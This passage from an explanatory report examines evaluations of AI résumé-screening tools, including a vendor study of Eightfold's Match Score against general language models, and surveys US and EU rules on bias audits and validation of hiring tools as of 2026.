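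In a larger test, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared Match Score, a screening model that their employer, Eightfold, makes and sells, with nine general language models. They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful after an outcome such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best language models.

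A model trained on hiring decisions would be expected to predict them better than models that have seen no examples. A more serious problem is that Anzenberg and colleagues don't say whether recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made the decisions. If they had, the product was partly predicting its own influence. Suppose recruiters follow a tool's advice on 40% of candidates, picking those who score in the top half, and toss a coin for the rest. A tool that scored candidates at random would then have an AUC of 0.70.

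Eightfold's product also did better on impact ratios. Its lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios were between 0.64 and 0.81. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, which compares Native American applicants with Asian ones, was 0.774. The interval ran from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the true ratio may not have been below four-fifths. GPT-4o passed Black applicants 96% as often as White ones. All the language models in this test are now old, so an employer choosing a tool today would be better served by new results, preferably from a source that doesn't sell hiring tools.

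Both studies treated the companies' own decisions as the correct answers, so a high AUC shows agreement with employers, not good job performance.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, American rules mostly cover whether a tool treats groups equally, and they require evidence of competence only in some circumstances. The European Union's AI Act addresses accuracy more directly.

| Rule | Evidence about groups | Evidence of competence |
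|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly audit of impact ratios | None |
| US Uniform Guidelines | Records of selection rates | Only if there is adverse impact |
| Lawsuits under Title VII | The person suing must show an unequal effect | Only if they succeed in showing it |
| Illinois | No audit, but discriminatory effects are illegal | None in advance |
| California | Testing is optional but can help in court | Only if there is adverse impact |
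| EU AI Act | Checks for bias, with no set ratio | Vendors must state how accurate the system is |

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good workers.

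Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, which is how pymetrics' gaps disappeared. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool, so many publish nothing.

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes their central rule, under which a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination "unless the procedure has been validated in accordance with these guidelines". An employer doesn't have to validate a tool that has no adverse impact. An employer can validate a procedure by showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that it tests a sample of the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job needs.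 A high correct-choice rate on planted résumés would not be evidence that a tool's scores correlate with job performance.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the law behind the Guidelines, follows a similar order. A person who sues must first show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. An impact ratio is evidence for the first step, a validity study for the second, and a comparison of several tools on the same applicants for the third.

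The federal government is now abandoning much of this. The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026, which quotes the Guidelines, concludes that they are unlawful. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the opinion calls the validation process "incomprehensible". The opinion reads Title VII to mean that courts should presume selection procedures are job-related, and that an employer needs only a rational business reason for using one. If courts accept this reading, employers will need very little evidence that a hiring tool works.

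The change is still incomplete. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or stop individuals from suing. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires selection methods to be job-related. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that two weeks after the opinion, the government renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, intends to rescind the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. It planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, so employers should check whether the Guidelines still apply.

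Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. California requires employers to keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years, and courts there can consider whether an employer tested for bias.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Vendors must examine their data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Employers must monitor the system in use. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so the date may have changed. The Act doesn't specify what a hiring tool should be accurate about, so a vendor could report how often its tool agrees with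 recruiters, which is much easier to measure than how well the people it recommends do the job.
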